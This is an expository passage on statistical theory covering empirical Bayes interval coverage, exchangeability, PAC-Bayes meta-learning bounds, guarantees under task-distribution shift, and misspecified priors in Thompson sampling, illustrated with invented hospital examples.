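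*Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) proves that assuming a smoother prior makes the coverage error shrink faster, as a power of the number of tasks instead of its logarithm. In one application, the resulting sets averaged 4.44 in length, compared with 10.07 for standard confidence intervals. *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) extends the method to counts. In its simulations, the sets were the shortest of those compared while keeping the desired coverage.

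These sets are short partly because they only need correct coverage on average across tasks. Each set contains the values whose posterior density is above a threshold shared by all tasks. A task with a widely spread posterior has more of its probability below the threshold, so it can get less than 95% coverage while a task with a concentrated posterior gets more.

No method can accurately estimate much about kinds of task that are rare in the records. If the true task means are normally distributed, about three quarters of collections of 100 tasks contain no task whose mean is more than three standard deviations from the average. The estimate of the prior's tail then depends mostly on assumptions about smoothness.

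### Which earlier tasks are relevant?

Even if the analyst has solved all of these problems and knows the distribution of the earlier tasks perfectly, they must still decide whether the new task comes from the same distribution.

Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, introduces the issue with a physicist who was expecting twin boys and asked how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that one third of twins are identical, which gives odds of 1 to 2. Identical twins are both boys half the time and fraternal twins a quarter of the time, so knowing that the twins are boys doubles the odds, making them even. In his *Rejoinder* to comments on the article, Efron describes a "leap of faith" in this calculation, which is the assumption that the doctor's figure is relevant as well as accurate. Fertility treatment, for example, makes fraternal twins more common, so one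 third would be too high for a mother who had received it, even if the figure came from millions of births.

Efron's main example is the batting averages of 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the highest average, 0.400, while the group average was 0.265. Shrinkage toward the group average lowered Clemente's estimate to 0.294, and he averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error across the 18 players by more than two thirds. It barely changed the size of the error for Clemente, because 0.294 was about as far below his later average as 0.400 was above it.

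Shrinkage pulled the estimate for Clemente, an unusually good hitter, too far toward the average of a group of less talented players. Efron calls this the Clemente problem. The error would be more serious if the 18 averages were cure rates for experimental drugs and shrinkage lowered the best drug's estimate from 0.400 to 0.294.

One response is to shrink exceptional cases less. In 1972, Efron and Morris proposed estimators that limit how far shrinkage can move an individual estimate, and *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) also gives the group less weight when a case looks exceptional. In *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation*, Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa (2021) prove that a single sufficiently extreme area makes the estimated spread so large that shrinkage disappears for every area. In their method, an extreme area has almost no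 influence on the prior and gets an interval based on its own data, while the other areas continue to borrow information from one another.

These methods work when the new task's data are clearly extreme, but Clemente's were not. Under the prior implied by Efron's figures, an average of 0.400 after 45 attempts is about 1.8 standard deviations above the expected value. Among 18 players, about one should be that far from the centre in either direction by chance. The next three players in the table, with averages of 0.378, 0.356 and 0.333, all finished the season below 0.300, so shrinking their averages was correct. Fans knew Clemente was different because they had watched him in earlier seasons, which the data did not include.

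The missing assumption is called exchangeability. Tasks are exchangeable if swapping their labels would leave their joint distribution unchanged, so that nothing known in advance sets one apart from the others. Armstrong and colleagues show that exchangeability turns an average guarantee into one for a particular task, provided the analyst treats all the tasks alike. Every interval then has the same probability of containing its true value, so if the average probability is 95%, it is 95% for each task. Without exchangeability, the probability for the new task can take any value even when the average is 95%.

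Anyone who knows Clemente's record can't treat him as exchangeable with the other players. The analyst can sometimes restore exchangeability by including such knowledge in the model. For example, the neighbourhood study shrinks each zone's estimate towards a prediction based on the outcomes of its permanent residents, so only the deviations from these predictions have to be exchangeable. This approach requires earlier tasks that share the new task's relevant characteristics, and the analyst still has to decide which characteristics are relevant.

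The choice of which hospitals to base the prior on can change the interval considerably. For the invented hospital with 3 cases of kidney injury among ten patients, the prior from hospitals in general, with its average of 10%, gave an interval from about 6% to 25%. If the hospital is a transplant centre, and transplant centres average 25%, a prior based only on them, also worth 40 patients, gives an interval from about 15% to 39%. Both priors can accurately describe the hospitals they were estimated from.

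Efron called for a theory that would quantify how relevant group data are to an individual estimate. The best-known theorem about shrinkage guarantees a lower expected total squared error for any four or more true means, however unrelated, so it can't be used to identify which ones belong together. Kass (2010), in *Comment*, replied that evidence from other cases is sometimes better used informally, and that statistical uncertainty is typically smaller than all the other, unquantified uncertainties. Informal use may work for one hospital or one ballplayer, but Efron was concerned with studies of thousands of genes at once, where he thought researchers could not rely entirely on each case's own data.

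The repairs for estimation error and shape leave this question open because they all concern the population that produced the earlier tasks. Morris's widening disappears as that population becomes better known, and the bootstrap simulates new tasks from the prior fitted to the earlier ones. The robust interval allows for many shapes, but only those that match the population's estimated spread and kurtosis. A nonparametric method can recover the population's exact distribution, including the share of transplant centres, and still give an interval that is too low for a hospital the analyst knows is a transplant centre. Adding 10,000 general hospitals to the records would only make the estimate of the 10% average more precise.

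## What do PAC-Bayes bounds promise for a new task?

Guarantees for empirical Bayes intervals concern whether an interval contains a true value, whereas machine-learning theorists more often bound a predictor's expected loss. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is an upper limit on that loss which holds with high probability. It holds even if the prior is badly wrong, although a bad prior makes the limit higher. But to extend the bound to new tasks before their data arrive, theorists have to assume that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

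### A bound for one task

Take a single task with n observations and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong predictions. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior P over prediction rules. After seeing the data, the analyst can choose any posterior Q, and makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from Q. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, state McAllester's 1999 theorem in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every posterior satisfies

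expected loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) measures how far the distribution Q, chosen to fit the data, is from the prior P. The bound's margin is wider when fitting the data well requires a Q far from P.

The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution and the prior to be independent of them. A PAC-Bayes prior, unlike a Bayesian one, doesn't have to reflect the process that generated the data, as Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior*.

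In the normal model from earlier, the PAC-Bayes margin grows as the task becomes less typical, while the posterior interval keeps the same width. Let σ = τ = 1, with 100 observations whose average equals the task's true mean. The divergence between the Bayesian posterior and the prior is about 1.8 for a task at the prior mean, 6.2 for one three prior standard deviations away and 51 for one ten away. For any loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the corresponding margins are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.54.

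However, the margin is wide when data are scarce. With ten observations, it is at least 0.54 even if the posterior equals the prior.

### From one task to many

Theorists need a second step to say anything about a task with no data yet. In *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, Pentina and Lampert (2013) treat the prior as uncertain. Before any data arrive, the analyst chooses a hyper-prior, which is a distribution over priors, and then uses m earlier tasks to turn it into a hyper-posterior. For the invented hospitals, the hyper-prior could be a distribution over the two parameters of the beta prior, and the hyper-posterior might concentrate near 4 and 36. On a new task, the analyst draws a prior from the hyper-posterior and applies the same learning procedure as before.

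The bound limits the transfer error, which is the expected loss on a new task, averaged over the task distribution, each task's training data and the random choices of prior and prediction rule. The proof first bounds the expected loss on the earlier tasks by their training loss plus a margin, then adds a second margin to bound the expected loss on new tasks.

Let K be the divergence between the hyper-posterior and the hyper-prior, and Kᵢ the average divergence between task i's posterior and a prior drawn from the hyper-posterior. Amit and Meir's version is

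transfer error ≤ average training loss + W + T

where

W = (1/m) · Σᵢ √[(K + Kᵢ + ln(2mnᵢ/δ)) / (2(nᵢ − 1))]

T = √[(K + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

The within-task term W allows for the chance that training losses understate the expected loss on the earlier tasks, and it shrinks as those tasks get more observations. The task-distribution term T allows for the chance that the earlier tasks are unrepresentative, and it shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. If the earlier tasks are 20 hospitals, collecting data on a million patients from each would make W tiny but leave T unchanged.

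With K = 5 and δ = 0.05, T is 0.55 for 20 earlier tasks, 0.26 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. Suppose the models got 10% of the training cases wrong. Even if W were zero, the bound for 20 tasks would allow an error rate of 65% on new tasks, which is worse than tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions. For 1,000 tasks, it would allow 19%.

W can be the larger problem. If each Kᵢ is also 5, then with 1,000 tasks of 1,000 observations each, W is 0.12 and the total margin is 0.21. With only ten observations per task, W alone is 1.13. Theorists call a bound of 1 or more vacuous, because no predictor can have a loss above 1. So 1,000 small hospitals are not enough to keep this version of the bound from being vacuous, even though they would give a good estimate of a two-parameter beta prior.

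Pentina and Lampert's original version has the divergence outside the square root, which makes the task-distribution term 1.97 for 20 tasks and 0.28 for 1,000. The difference also matters for training. Amit and Meir trained neural networks on image tasks by minimising each bound. In one experiment, each task labelled handwritten digits differently. Networks trained with Amit and Meir's bound misclassified 0.9% of the images in new tasks, compared with 2.3% for similar networks trained from scratch. Networks trained with Pentina and Lampert's bound misclassified 83%, because the divergence terms outweighed the training loss.

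### PACOH's closed-form solution

Amit and Meir's method searches for the hyper-posterior and for a posterior on every earlier task at the same time, which takes a lot of memory when there are many tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues avoided this double search with PACOH, short for PAC-optimal hyper-posterior. Their bound uses two constants, λ for the tasks and β for the observations, which the analyst fixes in advance:

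transfer error ≤ average training loss + (1/m) · Σᵢ Kᵢ/β + (1/λ + 1/(mβ)) · K + C

C does not depend on the hyper-posterior. The bound also covers losses with no upper limit, such as log loss, if extreme losses are rare enough. The optimal hyper-posterior follows in three steps:

1. For a given prior P and task i, the best posterior minimises the training loss plus KL(Q, P)/β. The solution weights each rule h in proportion to P(h) · exp(−β · training loss of h). With log loss and β = n, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.
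2. With this posterior, the training loss and divergence for task i combine into −(1/β) · ln Zᵢ(P), where Zᵢ(P) is the average of exp(−β · training loss) over rules drawn from P. With log loss and β = n, it is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gave to the task's data.
3. What remains is an average over priors plus a multiple of K, so it has the same form as the problem in step 1, with priors in place of rules. The solution also has the same form:

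hyper-posterior(P) ∝ hyper-prior(P) · exp[λ/(mβ + λ) · Σᵢ ln Zᵢ(P)]

PACOH gives more weight to priors that predicted the earlier tasks well, but it favours them much less strongly than a standard hierarchical Bayesian model, where the factor before the sum would be 1. With λ = m and β = n, PACOH's factor is 1/(n + 1). Suppose each hospital has ten patients, and the sum of the log marginal likelihoods is 22 higher for one prior than for another. If both priors were equally plausible beforehand, the hierarchical model would give odds of about 3.6 billion to one in favour of the better prior, whereas PACOH would give about 7 to one. The smaller factor helps to prevent overfitting to a small number of earlier tasks.

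The choice of λ and β involves a trade-off. For losses between 0 and 1, setting λ = m and β = n leaves 0.25 in C, however much data there is. Setting λ = √m and β = √n makes C shrink to zero as the data grows, but the divergence terms then shrink more slowly than with the first choice. Rothfuss and colleagues describe their bound as much tighter than Amit and Meir's in most practical cases. In the example with 1,000 tasks of 1,000 observations, however, it is looser, with a margin of 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the constants, compared with 0.21 for Amit and Meir's.

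In their experiments, Rothfuss and colleagues approximated the hyper-posterior with a finite set of priors. If that set is treated as the hyper-posterior itself, its divergence from a continuous hyper-prior is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound. The formula is still useful for training. *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to learn a prior from several related tasks, and a client then applies that prior to its own optimisation problem.

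### More general and tighter bounds

*A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) later showed that many of these bounds are instances of one theorem, which allows different measures of the gap between training loss and expected loss, both within tasks and between them. Using the squared difference gives bounds with square roots, like Amit and Meir's. Other measures give "fast-rate" bounds, which are much tighter when the loss is small.

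*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) proves fast-rate bounds for tasks with unequal amounts of data. With 1,000 earlier tasks, K = 5 and δ = 0.05, as before, an expected loss of zero on those tasks gives a limit of 1.3% on the expected loss for a new task, compared with 9% in Amit and Meir's version. If the expected loss on the earlier tasks is 10%, the limit is about 15%, compared with 19%. The improvement is therefore smaller for problems with unpredictable outcomes, such as kidney injury.

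Zakerinia and Lampert also distinguish between weighting all tasks equally and weighting them by their number of observations. If the tasks are hospitals, equal weights suit someone who cares about each hospital, while weighting by observations suits someone who wants the fewest wrong predictions overall. A bound weighted by observations gives little weight to small hospitals, which most need a learned prior.

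*More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) replaces the distribution over priors with a distribution over learning algorithms. Its bound then covers methods that learn image features, starting weights or the optimisation procedure. The within-task term of the bound also pools the observations from all tasks. For 1,000 tasks of ten observations each, with the same divergences as before, this term falls from 1.13 to 0.50.

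Other research uses information theory to bound the same gap, and *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) proposes a common framework for these bounds. According to Zakerinia and colleagues, such bounds typically hold on average over the training tasks rather than with high probability, and are harder to compute.

### Are the published bounds below 1?

On simple problems, a few bounds are non-vacuous for a new task before any of its data arrive. Zakerinia and colleagues compared six bounds on simulated yes-or-no tasks with two input variables and five observations per task. Their own bound fell below 1 with ten earlier tasks, while the others were vacuous with fewer than 20. Random guessing has an expected error of 0.5 on such tasks, so a bound just below 1 is of little practical use.

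Deep networks are much harder to bound because they have so many weights. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describe earlier PAC-Bayes meta-learning bounds as either impossible to compute for deep networks or vacuous by several orders of magnitude. They build each task's network from a small set of shared components, so that it takes far fewer numbers to describe. For 30 tasks with shuffled images of digits, about 32 numbers per task were enough to reach the target accuracy with networks of 21,840 weights. The length of the compressed description then replaces the divergence in the bound.

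The table shows the resulting upper limits on the error rate. The column for earlier tasks gives a limit on their average error. The other two columns give limits for a single new task, computed using that task's own labelled data.

| Data | Earlier tasks | New task, with learned components | New task, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shuffled pixels | 0.196 | 0.151 | 0.604 |
| Digits, permuted labels | 0.350 | 0.497 | 0.581 |
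| Folktables (tabular data) | 0.388 | 0.401 | 0.548 |
| Products (text data) | 0.203 | 0.161 | 0.261 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformer | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.700 |
| CIFAR-100 images, vision transformer | 0.658 | 0.606 | 0.911 |

All of these limits are below 1, but some are not very informative. Folktables consists of yes-or-no tasks, where random guessing has an expected error of 0.5. The limit of 0.548 for training from scratch is worse than that, and 0.401 is only slightly better.

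The bounds for a new task apply even if that task has nothing in common with the earlier ones. The shared components were fixed before the new labels arrived, so a one-task bound applies, and it requires no assumption about how tasks are related. If the components suit the new task poorly, the network either fits the training data badly or needs a longer description, and the bound rises. This makes the one-task bound more reliable than a posterior interval on a novel task, but it is useful only with enough labelled data from that task.

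Amit and Meir's experiments suggest how a learned prior can become unsuitable. When the tasks differed in their labels, the learned prior kept the lower layers of the network nearly fixed and left the output layer free to change. When the tasks differed in the order of their pixels, it kept the output layer nearly fixed and left the lower layers free to change. With a prior learned from one group of tasks, the changes needed for the other group would therefore produce a high divergence.

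### The limit is an average over tasks

Before the new task's data arrive, the meta-learning bound limits only the average loss over the task distribution. Failures on rare tasks barely affect this average, just as they barely affect average coverage. If predictions at the invented hospitals with kidney injury rates above 30% went from always right to always wrong, the average loss would rise by less than 0.001, compared with the margin of 0.09.

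A limit on the average loss also limits the share of tasks that can fail badly. If the transfer error is at most 0.2, at most a quarter of tasks can have an expected loss of 0.8 or more. But this doesn't identify which tasks those are, so an analyst who selects a hospital because it is unusual, such as the transplant centre, can't apply the one-quarter limit to it. The 5% failure probability is the chance that the earlier tasks and their data were so unrepresentative that the limit on the average is wrong, not the chance that an individual task fails.

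The new task must also have a similar amount of data to the earlier ones. In Amit and Meir's definition, the task distribution determines the number of observations as well as the process that generates them. A bound computed from hospitals with thousands of patients doesn't directly cover a new hospital with ten, even if its patients are similar. Rothfuss and colleagues mention a 2021 extension by Ding and colleagues for new tasks with much less data than the earlier ones. Other bounds allow the task distribution itself to change, but they need an extra term or assumption.

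### What a low loss implies about calibration

Most of the numerical bounds above concern the error rate, which depends on the predicted class but not on the stated confidence. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has the same error rate whether it reports 90% or 99.9% confidence.

An error bound limits overconfidence to some extent. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a classifier's average overconfidence is at most its error rate. For the new task with shuffled digits, the bound of 0.151 means average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points. For the CIFAR-100 task, the figure is 61 points. An error bound doesn't limit underconfidence in the same way, since a classifier that is always right could report only 51% confidence on every yes-or-no question.

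A bound on log loss seems more promising because log loss depends on the probabilities themselves. For yes-or-no outcomes, let f be a forecast and c the true frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. The expected log loss is then

E[kl(c, f)] + E[−c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)]

where kl(c, f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a yes-or-no outcome with probability c and one with probability f. The first expectation is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. Neither can be negative, so if the log loss is at most B, the calibration error is also at most B. Pinsker's inequality, kl(c, f) ≥ 2(c − f)², turns this into a limit on the average gap between stated and true probabilities:

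E|c − f| ≤ √(B/2)

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a rule drawn at random from the posterior. Averaging the forecasts of many rules cannot increase the expected log loss, so a bound on that loss also holds for the posterior predictive distribution.

This limit is weak. In the example of the two hospitals with risks of 90% and 10%, the forecaster who said 99% and 1% had a log loss of 0.470. From that figure alone, an analyst could conclude that the average gap between the forecasts and the true risks was at most 48 percentage points, when it was actually 9.

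To guarantee an average gap of at most 5 percentage points in this way, the log loss would have to be 0.005 or less. That is impossible at these two hospitals, where even a forecaster who knows the true risks has a log loss of 0.325. More data can't reduce that 0.325, because it comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes.

An analyst who knew the refinement error could subtract it from the bound to get a tighter limit on the calibration error, but that limit would still be too loose. If all forecasts lie between 1% and 99%, the log loss has a range of about 4.6, and Amit and Meir's task-distribution term for 1,000 tasks is 4.6 × 0.088, or about 0.41. Even if the within-task term were zero and the training loss equalled the refinement error, the average gap could be as large as 45 percentage points. Lowering this limit to 5 points would take more than 10 million earlier tasks with K =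 5. PACOH improved measured calibration in most of its test environments, but this experimental result does not follow from the bound.

An analyst interested in coverage could instead define the loss as 1 when a prediction interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. A PAC-Bayes bound would then limit the average miss rate on new tasks. If the intervals missed 5% of the training outcomes, the margin of 0.21 for 1,000 tasks of 1,000 observations would guarantee average coverage of about 74%, though coverage on any one new task could still be zero.

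## What can still be guaranteed when the task distribution changes?

Average coverage and the PAC-Bayes meta-learning bounds assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If the distribution changes by a known amount, a weaker guarantee still holds. How much weaker depends on how theorists measure the change, and the common measures can give very different values for the same pair of distributions.

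### How far average coverage can fall

Suppose a learned prior P describes the earlier tasks exactly, but new tasks come from another distribution P′. The likelihood still correctly describes how each task generates its data. Let c(θ) be the coverage of the 95% interval for a task with true value θ. It depends on P, which is used to compute the interval, but not on how often tasks with that value occur.

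Average coverage is the mean of c(θ) over tasks, which is 95% if the tasks come from P. The total-variation distance TV(P, P′) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Since c(θ) is always between 0 and 1, its mean can't change by more than this distance, so

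average coverage under P′ ≥ 0.95 − TV(P, P′)

A distance of 0.1 therefore leaves average coverage of at least 85%. For example, suppose one in ten new hospitals is of a new kind and the rest are like the earlier ones. Even if the intervals miss at every hospital of the new kind, average coverage is 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%.

Most changes do less damage than the bound allows. In the normal model with σ = τ and one observation per task, suppose the average of the new tasks moves away from the prior mean while their spread stays the same.

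| Shift, in prior standard deviations | Total-variation distance | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 85% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 57% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 27% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8% | 44% |

With sixteen observations per task, actual coverage at a shift of three standard deviations rises to 89%. The guaranteed coverage stays at 8% because it depends only on the two task distributions.

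Total variation also ignores how close two tasks are. Average coverage was about 81% for the earlier mix of hospitals with rates of exactly 10% and 20%, but the bound guarantees nothing for that mix. The beta prior gives zero probability to any exact rate, so its distance from the mix is 1. The same is true of any single hospital. A guarantee of zero is appropriate for a task outside the prior's support, where coverage can be zero, but under a continuous prior the bound also guarantees nothing for a typical task.

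In practice, the analyst has only an estimate of P. The loss of coverage is then at most the distance from the estimate to P plus the distance from P to P′. Using data from more earlier tasks reduces the first distance but not the second.

### Bounds with a term for the shift

The same division appears in bounds on expected loss. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) covers the case where earlier tasks come from a source distribution and new tasks from a different target distribution. Its example is a health application that learns from one population of users and is then used in another.

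Their first bound limits the gap between the expected loss on a new target task and the training loss on the earlier tasks, averaged over the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m earlier tasks, all from the source distribution, it is

average gap ≤ (1/m) · Σᵢ √[(D + Iᵢ)/2] + W

Iᵢ is the mutual information between the learned prior and the data of task i. It measures how strongly the prior depends on that task and should shrink as the number of tasks grows. W accounts for the limited data in the new task and should shrink as that task gets more observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of a whole dataset under the source and the target. It depends only on the two populations, so collecting more source tasks doesn't change it, and the bound on the gap can't fall below √(D/2).

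For the invented hospitals, suppose the source is the original beta prior and the target is transplant centres, with beta parameters 10 and 30. The total-variation distance between them is about 0.81, so the coverage bound guarantees only 14%. With ten patients per hospital, the actual average coverage is about 42%, D is about 0.62, and the shift alone adds 0.55 to the limit on the loss.

The shift term grows with more patients, because larger datasets make the two kinds of hospital easier to tell apart. D rises towards the divergence between the two beta distributions, about 4.0, so the shift term approaches 1.42 and the bound becomes vacuous. Yet the extra patients would improve the predictions at each transplant centre, because their data would outweigh the prior.

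Jose and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version, which holds with high probability. It compares the probabilities of the earlier tasks themselves. If tᵢ is the i-th earlier task and K is the divergence between hyper-posterior and hyper-prior, the term for the task distribution becomes

√[(Σᵢ ln(P(tᵢ)/P′(tᵢ)) + K + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

The sum of log-likelihood ratios grows roughly in proportion to m, so dividing by m doesn't remove it. With 1,000 earlier hospitals, K = 5 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.07 if the new hospitals come from the same distribution and about 1.42 if they are transplant centres. The second figure would be almost the same with a million earlier hospitals.

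### What an infinite ratio means

If an earlier task can't occur among the new ones, P′(tᵢ) is zero and the ratio is infinite. Jose and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every source task is possible under the target distribution.

This condition is the reverse of the one for a Bayesian posterior, which fails when a new task is impossible under the prior. Suppose half of the new tasks are like the earlier ones and half are of a kind that the prior rules out. The probability of each earlier task has halved, so every ratio is 2 and the shift term approaches √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59. The bound stays finite because the loss on the unfamiliar half can't exceed 1. But if only one familiar kind of task still occurs, the ratio for the others is infinite, even though no new kind has appeared.

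The bound can therefore be finite even when a large share of the new tasks are novel, and it can be infinite when the new tasks are only a narrower selection of the old ones. A single task is the narrowest possible selection, so the PAC-Bayes version gives no guarantee for a single new task unless all the earlier tasks were identical to it.

Recent theory addresses the case where training covers many kinds of task and testing only a few. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) first derives a bound with a mismatch term that remains however many training tasks there are. A second bound, for test tasks that are a subset of the training tasks, avoids a divergence term that can be infinite. It divides a sum over all the training tasks by the number of relevant ones, so Liu notes that adding weakly related tasks may make the bound worse.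 This doesn't prove that performance gets worse, but it means that a large total number of training tasks doesn't strengthen the guarantee if few of them are relevant.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares an unseen target with a weighted mixture of the earlier domains, whose weights can differ from the domains' original proportions. Its bound holds for any mixture weights, so an analyst who knew that half of the new hospitals would be transplant centres could give the earlier transplant centres half of the weight. Reweighting helps when the proportions change, but it cannot add a mechanism that is absent from all the earlier domains.

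### A test with two populations

Jose and colleagues tested their theory on a problem much like the hospital example. Each task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a few observations. They drew each task's true rate from a beta distribution with an average of 17% for source tasks and 44% for target tasks. They centred the prediction on a weighted average of the task's observed rate (55%) and a value learned from all the training tasks (45%), and used squared error as the loss.

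In one experiment, 52% of the training tasks came from the target population and the other 48% from the source. Even so, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new target tasks levelled off above zero as the numbers of tasks and observations grew together.

Part of this gap comes from outcomes being less predictable in the target population, rather than from the learned value. Even a forecaster who knew every task's true rate would have an average squared error of 0.222 on target tasks, compared with 0.125 on source tasks. The bound limits how misleading the training loss is, which is different from how much a better prior would help.

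When Jose and colleagues varied the average rate of the source tasks, with ten training tasks of five observations each, the gap, like the divergence D, was small when the two populations were similar and grew as they moved apart. This supports using D to judge which shifts are worse, even when √(D/2) is too large to be a useful limit.

The experimenters also varied the weight of the source tasks in training. The best weight was generally between zero and one, and a related bound predicted it accurately. With 23 training tasks, 40% of them from the source, using some of the less relevant data worked better than discarding it all. But computing this bound required knowing both task distributions, which the experimenters did because they had chosen them.

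The PAC-Bayes bound also leads to a training method, similar in form to PACOH, that replaces a single learned value with a distribution over values. This reduced the loss on new target tasks when there were few tasks and observations. The shift term makes the guarantee account for the change in task distribution, but it doesn't depend on the hyper-posterior, so it doesn't affect the minimisation. For given data and weights, the method learns the same prior whether the shift is large or small.

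### How similar must the tasks be?

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, instead measure how much tasks from a single distribution differ from one another. They call tasks ε-related if the divergence between the datasets of two independently drawn tasks is at most ε on average.

For normal tasks with n observations each, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two tasks is nτ²/σ², or n/n₀, where n₀ is the number of observations the prior is worth. In the Minnesota radon data, n₀ is about 6.6, so two counties with ten measured homes each have an average divergence of about 1.5. Tasks are closely related by this measure when the prior outweighs the data, which is also when a task's own data can do least to correct a misplaced prior.

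The divergence is infinite if one task can produce data that another can't. Jose and Simeone therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. It equals ln 2 for any two tasks that have no possible data in common, however much they differ.

Their bound applies to the absolute value of the gap, averaged over combinations of training tasks and new task, so that an unexpectedly easy task can't cancel an unexpectedly hard one. This average generally doesn't vanish with unlimited tasks and data, even if the task distribution never changes, because a single new task can be far from the average task.

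Guan and Lu (2022), in *Task Relatedness-Based Generalization Bounds for Meta Learning*, call two tasks related if a one-to-one transformation converts one into the other. Their generalization bound shrinks as 1/√(mn), where mn is the total number of observations across all tasks. They show that this condition holds whenever the space of possible observations is complete and separable, which includes ordinary numerical data. The theorem therefore applies widely, but for the same reason, relatedness in this sense can't distinguish familiar tasks from novel ones.

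Other recent work, such as *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, keeps the assumption of a common task distribution. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) shows that if the source tasks are assumed to be diverse enough, the leading error term shrinks with both the number of tasks and the amount of data in each. Without that assumption, the leading term shrinks only with the number of tasks, and old tasks are connected to new ones only by the shared distribution, so a change in that distribution removes the connection.

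### When a wrong prior guides decisions

A wrong prior can do further damage when it is used to choose which data to collect. For example, a news website that recommends articles to a new user one at a time records whether the user clicks on each one, but not whether the user would have clicked on articles it didn't recommend. Problems of this kind are called bandits.

Thompson sampling is a common Bayesian method for bandit problems, such as choosing which article to recommend. Before each recommendation, it draws one possible set of click rates from the posterior and recommends the article with the highest rate in that draw. The probability that it recommends an article therefore equals the posterior probability that the article has the highest click rate.

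Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling with the right prior and with a wrong one. Let H be the number of decisions, called the horizon, and let B be the most by which the average rewards of two actions can differ. The two versions' expected total rewards then differ by at most

2H² · TV · B

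where TV is the distance between the two priors. With five recommendations, a reward of 1 per click and a distance of 0.01, the wrong prior costs at most half a click. At a distance of 0.1 the limit is five clicks, which is all that anyone could lose. In general, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2H), or 0.005 for 100 decisions.

The proof has three steps:

1. Particular data can greatly magnify the difference between two priors. But averaged over the data that arise under the right prior, the distance between the two posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors.
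2. At each decision, the two versions therefore choose differently with an average probability of at most 2 · TV. Over H decisions, the probability that they ever part ways is at most 2H · TV.
3. Once they part ways, the loss is at most B per decision, or HB in total. Multiplying this by the probability in step 2 gives the bound.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a case in which the square of the horizon is necessary, so it is not just an artefact of a crude proof. Among a very large number of ordinary actions, one gives a reward of almost 1 and the others give almost nothing. One extra action has a small probability ε of giving a reward of exactly 1. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward that identifies the good ordinary action.

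With the right prior, Thompson sampling takes the extra action with probability of about ε at each step, because that action might be the best. It usually isn't, but taking it reveals which action is good, and Thompson sampling then gets a reward of almost 1 at every later step. The wrong prior differs only in giving no probability to the extra action being the best, so the distance between the priors is ε. With this prior, Thompson sampling never takes the extra action and gets almost no reward. The expected loss is about εH²/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Simchowitz and colleagues call this prior contrived, and typical losses may be much smaller. But no bound that uses only the horizon, the distance and the reward range can be more than about four times tighter than this upper bound.

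This example also shows how a small error about the support can persist. An agent with the wrong prior would need data from the extra action to identify the good one, but under that prior it never takes the extra action.

### A grain of truth

A traditional defence of Bayesian methods is that the prior only has to give the actual task some positive probability, a "grain of truth". With enough decisions, the data should overcome a bad prior and the algorithm should converge to the best policy. Simchowitz and colleagues accept this for very long horizons but consider it uninformative for short ones, such as when a user leaves a website after a few articles.

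In the earlier example, the prior odds were a million to one against a 30% hospital, and ten patients typically bring them down only to about 200,000 to one. The prior does give a 30% hospital some probability, but every forecast for those first patients is practically the same as if it gave none.

Learning the prior more accurately helps, but it requires more earlier tasks. For yes-or-no rewards and beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of earlier tasks sufficient to learn the prior to within a distance ε grows as 1/ε². If the horizon doubles, keeping the same limit on the loss requires a distance four times smaller, and so 16 times as many earlier tasks under this result. All of these tasks must come from the distribution that will produce the new tasks.

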